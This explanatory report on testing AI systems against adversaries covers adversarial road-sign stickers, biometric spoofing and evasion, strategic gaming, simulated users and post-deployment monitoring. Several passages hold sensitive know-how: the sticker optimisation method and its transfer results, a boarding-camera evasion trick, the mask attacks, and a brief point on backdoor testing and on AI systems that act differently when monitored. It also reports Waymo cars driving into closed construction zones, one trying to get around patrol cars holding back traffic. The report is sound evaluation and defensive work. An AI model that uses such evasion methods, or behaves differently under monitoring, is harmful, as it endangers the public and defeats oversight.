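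The committee considered it intractable to test every backdoor trigger that an opponent might have planted. It proposed instead that testers simulate a backdoor attack to make the model fail, and check whether a separate monitor detects the failure. This is feasible, but it only covers failures that the monitor can detect.

Computer security does not stop someone from painting a vehicle or putting up a decoy. The committee also accepted that an attack developed on a substitute model might work on the real one, which is called a transfer attack. Experiments with road signs provide some direct evidence of how often this works in practice.

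### Altered road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier would read it as a different sign of their choice. They designed the stickers to look like graffiti. Their method, called RP2, chooses the change $\delta$ to the sign that makes the following sum as small as possible:

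$$\lambda\,\lVert M\delta \rVert + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[J\big(f(x + T(M\delta)),\, y^{*}\big)\big].$$

The mask $M$ confines the change to the places where the stickers will go, and the first term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the change small. NPS, the "non-printability score", penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term measures how far the classifier's answer $f$ is from the wrong answer $y^{*}$ that the attacker wants, averaged over many pictures $x$ of the sign. $T$ fits the stickers to the sign's position in each picture. The pictures included real photographs from different distances and angles, because the researchers expected computer-generated variations to miss some physical effects.

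The stickers fooled the classifier in 100% of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car, which showed that a printed attack could survive changes of distance and angle. The tests did not show that a car would drive past a stop sign. The researchers had built the classifiers themselves and knew everything about them. The classifiers also worked on pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in the scene.

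This difference led to an early dispute. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported the opposing result, and Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had attacked classifiers, not detectors. A follow-up, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), extended the method so that stop signs disappeared from a detector's output. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's system in real driving conditions.

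One car could be an exception, so Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025). One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which made five functions to attack. The team tried to hide signs from the cars with three published methods: the detector version of RP2, and two they call SIB and FTE. Because the cars' own software was secret, they developed each attack on two publicly available AI models. The five functions, three methods and two models gave 30 combinations, and the team drove past each altered sign three times.

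Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time. The altered signs had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, they worked on all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on cars | Average success on the model it was built for | The same, allowing for a car's memory |
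|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The published figures did not predict which method would work. FTE had by far the highest published rate but failed on every car, including in the stop-sign tests that the other two methods passed.

The memory in the last column is Wang and colleagues' main explanation for the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for between one and three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. If the approach contains $m$ such moments and the attack works with probability $f_i$ at moment $i$, then

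$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} f_i, \qquad P(\text{fake sign appears}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1 - f_i).$$

An attack that works half the time at each of five moments hides a real sign in only 3% of approaches, because it must work all five times. A fake-sign attack with the same success rate fools the car in 97% of approaches, because it needs to work only once. A laboratory that averaged over the video frames would report a 50% success rate for both.

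Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only car the attacks fooled had it. The researchers call memory one potential major factor and acknowledge that they cannot look inside the cars to find the others.

The test conditions may also have favoured the cars. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at that speed, but only about three at 35 mph. If a car with memory needs one second to register a sign, and the attack works half the time in each second, the sign would stay hidden in about one approach in eight at 35 mph and almost never at 5 mph. Three runs is also a small sample, and if the runs were independent, three failures would still be consistent with an attack success rate as high as 63%. The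 researchers think more runs would have changed little, since each approach already gave the car several chances to recognise the sign.

They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That is too generous, because the calculation counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands and none from the fifth.

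The 6.67% figure is the wrong measure of the threat from a determined attacker, because it averages over attacks and cars, and an attacker would not choose among them at random. On one car's stop-sign function, two of the six designs worked every time. Trying all the signs took the team a little over two hours per car, so somebody who owned that model could find a working design in an afternoon. The low figure is much more reassuring about an attacker who wants one sign to fool every passing car, because neither design worked on any other car.

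The study did not test fake signs on real cars, and they may well be the greater danger. When Wang and colleagues applied their formula to measurements on six publicly available models, SIB's attack for hiding a sign had a transfer success rate of 12.4%, compared with 64.2% for its attack for creating one. A sudden false stop sign could make a car brake in front of traffic.

### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

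ISO 21448, a standard for carmakers published in 2022, covers some of these problems. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", which means safety from hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. A camera may work as designed and still fail to see a white lorry against a bright sky. The standard calls the circumstances that set off such a failure a triggering condition. Low sun, spray from a lorry, a snow-covered sign or foreseeable misuse by the driver could each be one.

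Engineers following the standard classify driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. To reduce the known hazards, they look for triggering conditions in the design and in past incidents, test how the car responds to each, and improve the system or restrict where it may operate if the risk is too high. To find unknown hazards, they use long road trials, varied simulations and reports from cars in service. They can never prove that they have found every hazard, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

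The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse of a function. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. Snow on a stop sign and a sticker designed to hide the sign therefore fall under different processes, even if the camera fails in a similar way. Ordinary graffiti would fall under the same process as snow, because the vandal did not intend to affect cars.

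The reasons for testing accuracy and resistance to attack separately apply here too, but each team might leave altered signs for the other to test. Sharing results would help. For example, if the safety team finds that a half-covered sign disappears from the car's display, the security team learns where an attacker might start.

### Waymo's safety record and closed freeways

A self-driving system can have a good record over millions of miles and still have a serious weakness in one uncommon condition, as the robotaxi company Waymo has found. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's own comparison with human drivers, which works out at 841 fewer injury crashes. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million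 miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The results behind that average also differ by city. The institute found crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

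Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after several of its cars had driven on stretches closed for construction. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents involving closed construction zones and a recall of 4,000 vehicles. When it paused the rides, Waymo was also updating its software for flooded roads, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*.

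Waymo resumed freeway rides in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). In November, several of its cars entered another construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways, and that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company says there were no injuries or collisions.

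The crash statistics and the ban can both be justified, because driving into a closure without hitting anything doesn't raise the crash rate, however dangerous it is for the road workers. Even if all 13 earlier incidents had been crashes within the institute's 50 million miles, the rate would have risen only from 1.28 to 1.54 per million miles, still 62% below the human rate.

An evaluator should also divide the number of closed ramps and lanes the cars entered by the number they encountered, rather than by miles driven. Thirteen entries in 100,000 encounters would be a much better result than 13 in 200.

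*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, gives two reasons why a car "may enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones". The car may fail to recognise the zone, give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Testers can look for the recognition failure by staging closures with missing cones, unusual signs or poor light. The second failure appears only when a closure and another hazard occur together, so a car could have it and still pass every test of closures on an otherwise empty road.

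## Testing with users who do not cooperate

People can also make a system perform worse, for different reasons. Someone on a watchlist hides their face from a camera to defeat it. A loan applicant who moves money between accounts to raise a credit score doesn't mind the system working, as long as the result favours them. A patient who tells a medical chatbot about a headache but forgets to mention a stiff neck is only trying to get help.

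A single test can't cover evasion, gaming, and partial or wandering input. For evasion, testers need to measure how often the best available trick works. For gaming, they need to measure how people's behaviour changes once they know the rule. For partial or wandering input, they need to measure how often ordinary people end up with the right result, which can differ a lot from how often the system is right when given all the facts.

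### People who ignore the camera

Specialists in biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by traits such as their faces or fingerprints, have long distinguished degrees of cooperation. MeriTalk's *NIST's FIVE Report Reveals Complex Factors Behind Facial Recognition Technology* describes three, citing Patrick Grother of NIST. Cooperative subjects look straight at the camera, as they would for a passport photograph. Non-cooperative subjects may be turned away or partly hidden. Uncooperative subjects deliberately cover their faces, for instance with sunglasses and caps, and are the hardest to recognise.

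*Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2017) reports NIST's tests of 36 algorithms that 16 suppliers submitted in December 2015. The algorithms tried to identify people in video who were mostly unaware of the cameras, usually by comparing them with a file of portrait photographs. With 480 people on file, the most accurate supplier's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 1% of searches using boarding-gate video and 42% of searches using celebrity news footage.

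Those figures apply when an investigator looks through a list of candidates. A live alarm also needs a threshold, or it will keep going off for strangers. In about 20 hours of video from a transport concourse, with the threshold set to allow ten false alarms, the best algorithm missed 20% of the people in the file who appeared. When the file grew from 480 people to 48,000, the miss rate rose to 35%. Camera height also mattered. In a queue at a sports arena, one algorithm missed 63% of people with the camera at eight feet and 43% with it at six feet.

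The technology has since improved greatly. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithms from the 2024 round with those of 2015 on the same footage. The number of false alarms allowed varies by setting but is the same for both years.

| Setting | People on file | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
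| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Celebrity news footage | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The zeros are uncertain because the samples are small. The gate footage contains 250 actors, and even if the algorithm had recognised all of them, the true miss rate could still be about 1.2%. The concourse footage has only 50 actors, so a few people with unusual habits could change its figure.

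Both rounds leave out deliberate evasion. Grother and colleagues say that keeping one's head down or wearing a mask can be completely effective if the person knows where the cameras are. They also describe a fraud that needs no disguise, in a country that uses cameras at the aircraft door to confirm that visitors have left. A visitor who wants to overstay sends a friend in their place, and the friend looks down at a phone while boarding. The camera misses the face, the passenger list shows a departure, and the visitor stays. A miss rate of 5% among people who happen to look away does not predict how often this would work, because the friend looks away every time.

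### Masks, photographs and the worst attack type

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers people who try to fool a sensor. Its current edition, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), distinguishes impostors, who want the system to take them for somebody else, from concealers, who want it not to recognise them. It gives two reasons for testing them separately from ordinary users. Ordinary users are similar enough that a second group of volunteers should produce similar error rates, and including a significant number of uncooperative people would make those rates "almost useless". Attack methods are less uniform. Someone could define tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint by varying the material, thickness and moisture, and results for today's kinds would not carry over to next year's.

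The standard therefore sorts fakes into "species". A species is everything made to one recipe, such as fake fingerprints of the same material with different ridge patterns. Testers then calculate:

- **APCER**, the attack presentation classification error rate: the share of attacks of one species that the detector takes for genuine.
- **BPCER**, the bona fide presentation classification error rate: the share of good-faith presentations that the detector takes for attacks.
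- **IAPAR**, the impostor attack presentation accept rate: the share of impostor attacks of one species that get through the whole system.

APCER and IAPAR can differ because a mask that the detector takes for a real face may still not resemble the passport photograph.

Suppose testers of the invented identity check make 200 attempts each with printed photographs, phone screens and silicone masks. The detector lets through 2 attempts with photographs (1%), 4 with screens (2%) and 30 with masks (15%). The average is 6%, but the figure to report is 15%, because an attacker who knows about masks has no reason to use a photograph. Testers could also lower the average to about 2% without improving the system, by making another 2,000 attempts with photographs at the same 1% success rate.

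The standard ties the worst rate to a given "attack potential", which covers the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. If the realistic attacker in the bank's threat model can't obtain masks, the worst rate for that attacker is 2%, and the 15% rate applies to a better-funded attacker. In an ISO/IEC example with ten species, one system detects every attack of nine species and none of the tenth, or 90% overall, while another detects 85% of each. The first system has the better average but is less secure, because an attacker who learns of the tenth species can get in every time. The first system is the better choice only if something else prevents that attack.

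Picking the worst of many results biases the estimated error rate slightly upward. If a detector truly missed 5% of attacks of each of ten species, the worst result from 200 attempts per species would typically be around 7% by chance. To avoid this, testers can retest the worst species with fresh fakes and report the second result.

A newer measure in the standard adds IAPAR to the share of genuine users the system rejects, so a system can't score well by rejecting everyone. This weights the two errors equally, which is right for the invented bank when one user in 1,000 is an attacker and each fraud costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error. If one user in 100 is an attacker, the bank should give IAPAR ten times the weight.

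In practice, error rates vary as much as one would expect from the standard. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 detection algorithms from 45 developers on roughly 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of honest people. All 82 checked for impersonation, and 27 also had a mode for detecting evasion. The table gives the best result for each attack when the algorithm is allowed to wrongly flag 1% of honest people. NIST did not name the attacks that most developers had trouble with.

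| Attack | Missed when looking for impersonation | Missed when looking for evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, zoomed in to hide edges and hands | 0.5% | 6% |
| Silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Unnamed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Unnamed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

No single algorithm achieved all of these results. The two columns come from the same or nearly the same pictures, so a casino that wants to spot banned gamblers can't rely on the results of a test for banks. Part of the gap may exist because there were fewer evasion algorithms to pick the best from, but Ngan's team also saw differences between the two modes of the same algorithm.

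A developer can miss fewer attacks by flagging more honest users. For type 4 impersonation, the best algorithm at a stricter setting missed 1% of attacks but flagged 20% of honest users. Ngan and colleagues suggest strict settings where fraud is expensive, such as for access to bank accounts. For the invented bank, the better setting depends on how common attackers are. If one user in 1,000 attacks in this way, the lenient setting costs about 0.14 per user and the strict one 0.21. The strict setting costs less once more than about one user in 630 is an attacker.

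The test used stored images, so it left out systems that ask the user to blink or turn their head. It also excluded injection attacks, in which someone feeds a fake video to the software without showing anything to the camera. The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested both "active" systems, which require such actions, and "passive" ones, which do not. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active systems met the department's minimum standard for catching attacks, and two met its minimum standard for accepting honest users. Of the 12 passive systems, one met the standard for attacks and eight met the standard for honest users.

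That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks, flagged fewer than 0.5% of honest users and ran in 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia missed 3.3% of attacks, flagged 4.8% of honest users and took 23 seconds per transaction. In September the department extended the tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*).

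### People who game a known rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) defines gaming as something "not dishonest or against the rules" that gives a person an unintended advantage, and models it as a two-player game. The paper opens with the finding that the number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school. If a school used this number to select pupils, parents would soon buy an attic full of unread books.

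1. The "Jury", such as a bank, publishes a rule $f$ that accepts or rejects applicants.
2. The "Contestant", an applicant whose real characteristics are $x$, works out what it would cost to appear as $y$ instead. The cost is $c(x, y)$.
3. The applicant picks the appearance with the greatest benefit after costs, $\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y\,[\,f(y) - c(x, y)\,]$.
4. The bank applies its rule to the altered application, but its decision counts as correct only if it suits the original $x$.

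A hypothetical overdraft service scores applicants from 0 to 1 and accepts those who score at least 0.70. Everyone whose true score is 0.70 or more is a good customer. Passing is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising the score costs 4 per unit. (In Hardt's version the gain is 2, because rejection counts as −1 and acceptance as +1.) Applicants benefit from raising their scores to the pass mark if the rise needed is less than 1/4, so everyone with a true score above 0.45 can pass at a net gain.

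If the scores are spread evenly, 55% of applicants now pass instead of 30%, and the bank's accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The bank can raise the pass mark to 0.95. Only applicants whose original scores were above 0.70 can reach that, so the right people pass again.

| Published pass mark | Accuracy if nobody games | Accuracy if everyone does who gains by it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% | 75% |
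| 0.825 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 100% |

Raising the mark to 0.95 means that good customers with true scores between 0.70 and 0.95 must spend, on average, half the value of the overdraft to get what they already deserved. When fewer than half of applicants would game their scores, it also reduces accuracy, because the original mark is then the most accurate in this range.

An evaluator therefore most needs to measure the share of applicants who game the rule, but the model assumes that share. In the model, every applicant knows the exact rule and the cost of each change, faces the same costs as everyone else, and always takes the best option. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops the assumption of exact knowledge, so applicants must estimate an unpublished rule from what they can observe. Hardt and colleagues point out, however, that outsiders can often infer such a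 rule from its decisions.

The model's assumption about honesty is easier to miss. It classifies all applicants by their original characteristics, even if they have since changed. An applicant who pays off a debt to raise their score may really have become a better customer, but the model still counts the bank's approval as an error. Sending a forged payslip is fraud, which belongs in the tests with attackers. Testers should check what people did to raise their scores before calling it gaming.

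Such tests will still be needed even if the mathematics improves. Hardt's team found an efficient way to design near-optimal rules for a natural class of costs, including the cost of buying books. In experiments on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when gaming was modest and their estimate of the spammers' costs was flawed. But they also proved that, for costs in general, finding even an approximately best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar hardness result for the weaker goal of finding a rule that is only locally optimal.

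An evaluator can test for gaming directly by recruiting applicants, paying them for passing, and explaining the rule to a random half. If the informed half score higher but are no better as customers, the difference in scores is due to gaming.

### Retraining after people respond

Many companies deal with gaming by retraining the model on recent data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed where this leads. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear once a model with settings $\theta$ is in use. The company would like to minimise the error on the data its own model brings about,

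$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one case. Retraining does something else. It takes the data from the current model, finds the best settings for them, puts those into use and starts again:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it produces leaves its settings unchanged. It is the best model for that data, but another model might do better on the data that the other model would produce.

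The overdraft service shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that everyone who gains by gaming the score does so, scores have two decimal places, and the bank later learns who the good customers were. When the mark is 0.70, everyone who would otherwise score from just above 0.45 up to 0.70 scores exactly 0.70. Nearly all of them are bad customers, so retraining moves the mark to 0.71, and the applicants then bunch at 0.71. This continues until the twelfth round of retraining moves the mark to 0.82. Slightly more than half of the bunch are then good customers, so the bank has no reason to move the mark again. Its accuracy stays at about 88%, although a mark of 0.95 would have given 100%.

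Perdomo's team proved that retraining converges quickly to a nearly optimal point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data change only a little when the model does. A count of right and wrong decisions is not smooth, so that guarantee doesn't cover the overdraft service. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) showed that a broad class of learning methods converges to stability. A stable model can still be a poor one, so an evaluator should not take that result as evidence of accuracy.

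Predictions can also change the outcome. A bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues represent this with a coin whose chance of heads shifts towards the forecast. Suppose the chance is 70% before the forecast has any effect, and the forecast then raises it by one-fifth of the forecast's distance above 50%. A forecaster who ignores this effect says 70%, but heads comes up 74% of the time. A forecast of 75% is stable because heads then comes up 75% of the time. Yet a forecast of 83% has the lowest squared error, although heads comes up only 77% of the time, because the exaggerated forecast makes the result more predictable. So when a lending model's error falls after launch, evaluators should check whether the model is predicting defaults better or causing them.

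This framework requires much less knowledge of the users than Hardt's model does. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that the framework relies on smoothness assumptions about how people respond instead of modelling what they want. But it assumes that the same model always produces the same data. That assumption would fail for the overdraft service if word of a trick spread slowly, because a test in the first week would find far less gaming than one a year later.

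### People who leave things out

Some of the best evidence on well-meaning users comes from a randomised study of medical advice, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what condition might be involved and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group who could use whatever they normally would at home.

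Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and the model. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. GPT-4o still mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answer. So roughly half of the fall from 95% happened before the model made a useful suggestion, and the rest happened after. Training the model to ask more questions would address only the first loss.

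The participants were acting out a written case, and someone with real chest pain might describe it better, or might panic and describe it worse. The models tested are also long out of date. The 34.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about today's chatbots, but a control group is still a good idea for any such test. Without one, a developer could not tell whether people did badly because of the model or because the cases were hard.

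### Simulated users

Recruiting more than a thousand people is slow, so developers often have a language model play the user. When Bean's team tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants. A developer who relied on the simulated patients would have missed much of the problem.

One response is to make simulated users more difficult. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) adds four kinds of behaviour: asking for services the agent can't provide, drifting off the subject, showing impatience, and sending incomplete messages. Leading agents did significantly worse with these users than with cooperative ones on τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test, and MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about bookings and travel. Some agents invented information, and some conversations broke down altogether.

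The simulator always eventually supplies all the information the task requires, however awkwardly. This makes the test fair, because any failure is the agent's fault rather than the result of a missing booking number. It also makes the simulated users more helpful than some real ones, who never find the number or hang up.

Two studies from 2026 directly compared simulated users with people. *Lost in Simulation* recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulations underestimated success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They also represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English less accurately. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* ran τ-bench with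 451 people and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, too alike in style and seldom expressed frustration, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

The error goes in different directions on different tasks, so subtracting a fixed number of points from every score won't correct it. Developers can still use simulated users to find failures, since an agent that invents a refund policy for an impatient simulated user has a fault worth fixing. To estimate how often customers will encounter that fault, developers need to test with real customers on at least a sample of the same tasks.

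### Choosing whom to test with

| Test with | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited people | Real misunderstandings, with a known right answer | They have agreed to take part and may try harder than usual |
| Simulated users | Repeating one behaviour thousands of times | They may be more patient and better informed than people |
| Field data | Real motives, stakes and changes over time | The right answer is often unknown, and some user reports are false |

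Recruited people are the obvious choice for testing the hypothetical identity check against masks and thumbs over passport numbers, because a language model simulating a user can't appear in front of a camera. To test for gaming, evaluators need recruits who have something to gain, and then field data to see whether the trick spreads. For an agent that answers questions about overdrafts, the bank could start with simulated customers, then pay recruits to test the kinds of conversation that went wrong.

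Consent is easiest to get from recruits, but asking for it can change the behaviour under test. For example, people who read that a study concerns careless mistakes will take more care. Testers can describe the purpose in general terms, explain the details afterwards and let people withdraw their data. They should not mislead anyone about risks, and nobody with a real emergency should depend on a chatbot still under test. Field tests also record people who have not consented. In the concourse footage, the most accurate algorithm of 2015 detected more than 17,000 faces, most of them belonging to passers-by who were not on file.

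Testers also have to avoid counting confused people as attackers. ISO/IEC put everyone acting in good faith in the bona fide group, including people with little training or skill. Good faith is harder to judge from a picture. In its evasion test, NIST treated ordinary surgical and fabric face masks as an attack type, and the best algorithms detected all of them. That is useful to a passport office that needs to see the whole face, but most people who wear these masks are not trying to evade recognition.

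Suppose that 100 of the invented bank's 100,000 applicants are attackers, and 5,000 are honest but confused. A detector flags 90% of the attackers, 20% of the confused people and 0.5% of everyone else. It flags about 1,565 people, of whom 90 are attackers and 1,000 are confused. The overall BPCER is 1.5%, which looks excellent even though the rate for confused people is 20%. Testers can apply the standard's treatment of attacks to honest users too, by calculating the error rate separately for each group and reporting the worst.

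How an organization treats the people it flags matters at least as much as the rate. Hom and colleagues cite the US drugstore chain Rite Aid. The Federal Trade Commission said the chain's facial recognition system produced thousands of false matches, and barred the company from using such technology for five years. If the bank freezes the accounts of everyone its detector flags, it will lock out about 16 honest people for each attacker it stops. If it offers them a call with staff instead, most of the 1,000 confused applicants can sort out their photographs, and the attackers must pass another check.

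## Monitoring accuracy after deployment

In the tests described so far, someone knew the right answer. Staff knew which volunteers were posing as somebody else, and the drone testers knew when a drone was in the air. Once the hypothetical identity check opens to the public, the bank has to work out afterwards which of its decisions were right, and an attacker who has got in will try to stop it from finding out.

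### How a bank would measure accuracy in service

The bank starts by logging the decision, match score, photographs, phone model, time and software version for each applicant. It has to choose these fields before launch because an organisation cannot recover evidence that it never recorded, as Srivastava and Sah (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluability Gap*. They imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. Only one logs the cases in which doctors overrule the model, so only that hospital can later check whether the doctors or the model tended to be right.

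After deployment, a bank can learn whether a decision was correct when a wrongly rejected customer phones to complain, the owner of a stolen passport reports an account they never opened, or staff re-examine a sample of past decisions by hand. Monitored accuracy is the share of correct decisions among those for which the bank has an answer.

The answers can be slow to arrive. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a working fraud-detection system, which blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud. On about 78% of the accounts, the next two transactions happened within the same day. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for an answer the "blind period" and reports that payment companies commonly evaluate a fraud model over 120 days or more.

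During the blind period, companies rely on drift statistics, which need no correct answers. The most common one in finance is the population stability index (PSI). The monitor sorts scores into bands and compares the share of users in each band now, $a_i$, with the share in a reference period, $e_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

An index of zero means the shares have not changed, and companies typically treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift. Solozobov notes that this threshold has no theoretical basis. The index can rise because customers have learned to game the check, but also for a harmless reason, such as the launch of a phone with a better camera.

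### What NIST found about monitoring

NIST asks for monitoring under MEASURE 2.4, but practitioners have little agreed guidance on how to do it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the problems practitioners face, drawing on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories, shown here with examples from the invented bank.

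| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of decisions that were right |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Time the app takes to respond |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Share of applicants who give up |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Masks and fake video |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and policies | How long the bank keeps passport pictures |
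| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether some groups lose access to banking |

The categories are meant to be largely separate, but the report acknowledges some overlap. A successful impostor belongs under both functionality, because the system gave a wrong answer, and security. If separate teams handle the two categories, each could leave impostors to the other, as with altered road signs.

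Under functionality, the report describes practitioners who had trouble detecting drift, setting a baseline, and deciding how far performance could fall before somebody had to act. They also lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. That part does not discuss people who deliberately keep the correct answer from becoming known. Under human factors, one participant expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, so the replies would be unrepresentative.

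The security section lists one barrier of its own, detecting deceptive behaviour. By this, Rao and colleagues mean AI systems that act differently when monitored, which is also a concern for benchmark tests. They do not mean deceptive users, the bank's main problem. Participants from across the field complained of missing standards, and some did not know what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. The report describes these difficulties but offers no procedures. NIST said in its announcement, *New Report*, that it was still evaluating how best to help.

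### How successful frauds disappear from the figures

In the bank's records, an impostor who gets past the check looks the same as a satisfied customer. If the bank eventually learns of every ordinary error but never discovers any fraud, it will count its decision about every attacker as correct, whether the check stopped them or let them in.

| Share of attackers (invented) | True accuracy | Monitored accuracy |
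|---|---|---|
| None | 98.00% | 98.00% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97.94% | 98.00% |
| 1 in 100 | 97.42% | 98.02% |

Monitored accuracy rises slightly as attackers become more common, because the bank sees errors on 2% of its customers and none on attackers. It would not change if the attackers' success rate rose from 60% to 100%.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found errors of this kind that lasted for months. *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (Bagdoyan, 2025) reports that GAO staff invented 20 people and applied for subsidised health insurance in their names. The federal marketplace, which automatically compares applications with government records, approved all four applications submitted in October 2024, even though in some cases it never received documents it had requested. In September 2025, 18 of the 20 invented people had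 active cover, at a cost of over $10,000 a month. The marketplace received about 275,000 complaints from consumers in 2024 about enrolments or plan changes made without their consent, but an invented person cannot notice or report an account.

A good detector can also look bad when the correct answers arrive late. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a check on 20 accounts that a detector had flagged. The platform had since shut all of them, many because of later fraud cases. An evaluator using only the list of fraudsters known when the accounts were flagged would have counted the ones tied to later cases as false alarms.

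### How rejections hide errors

The bank gets no confirmation from the thieves its check correctly rejects, and customers it wrongly rejects may go to another bank without complaining. If half of these customers do so, the bank will see an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 2%.

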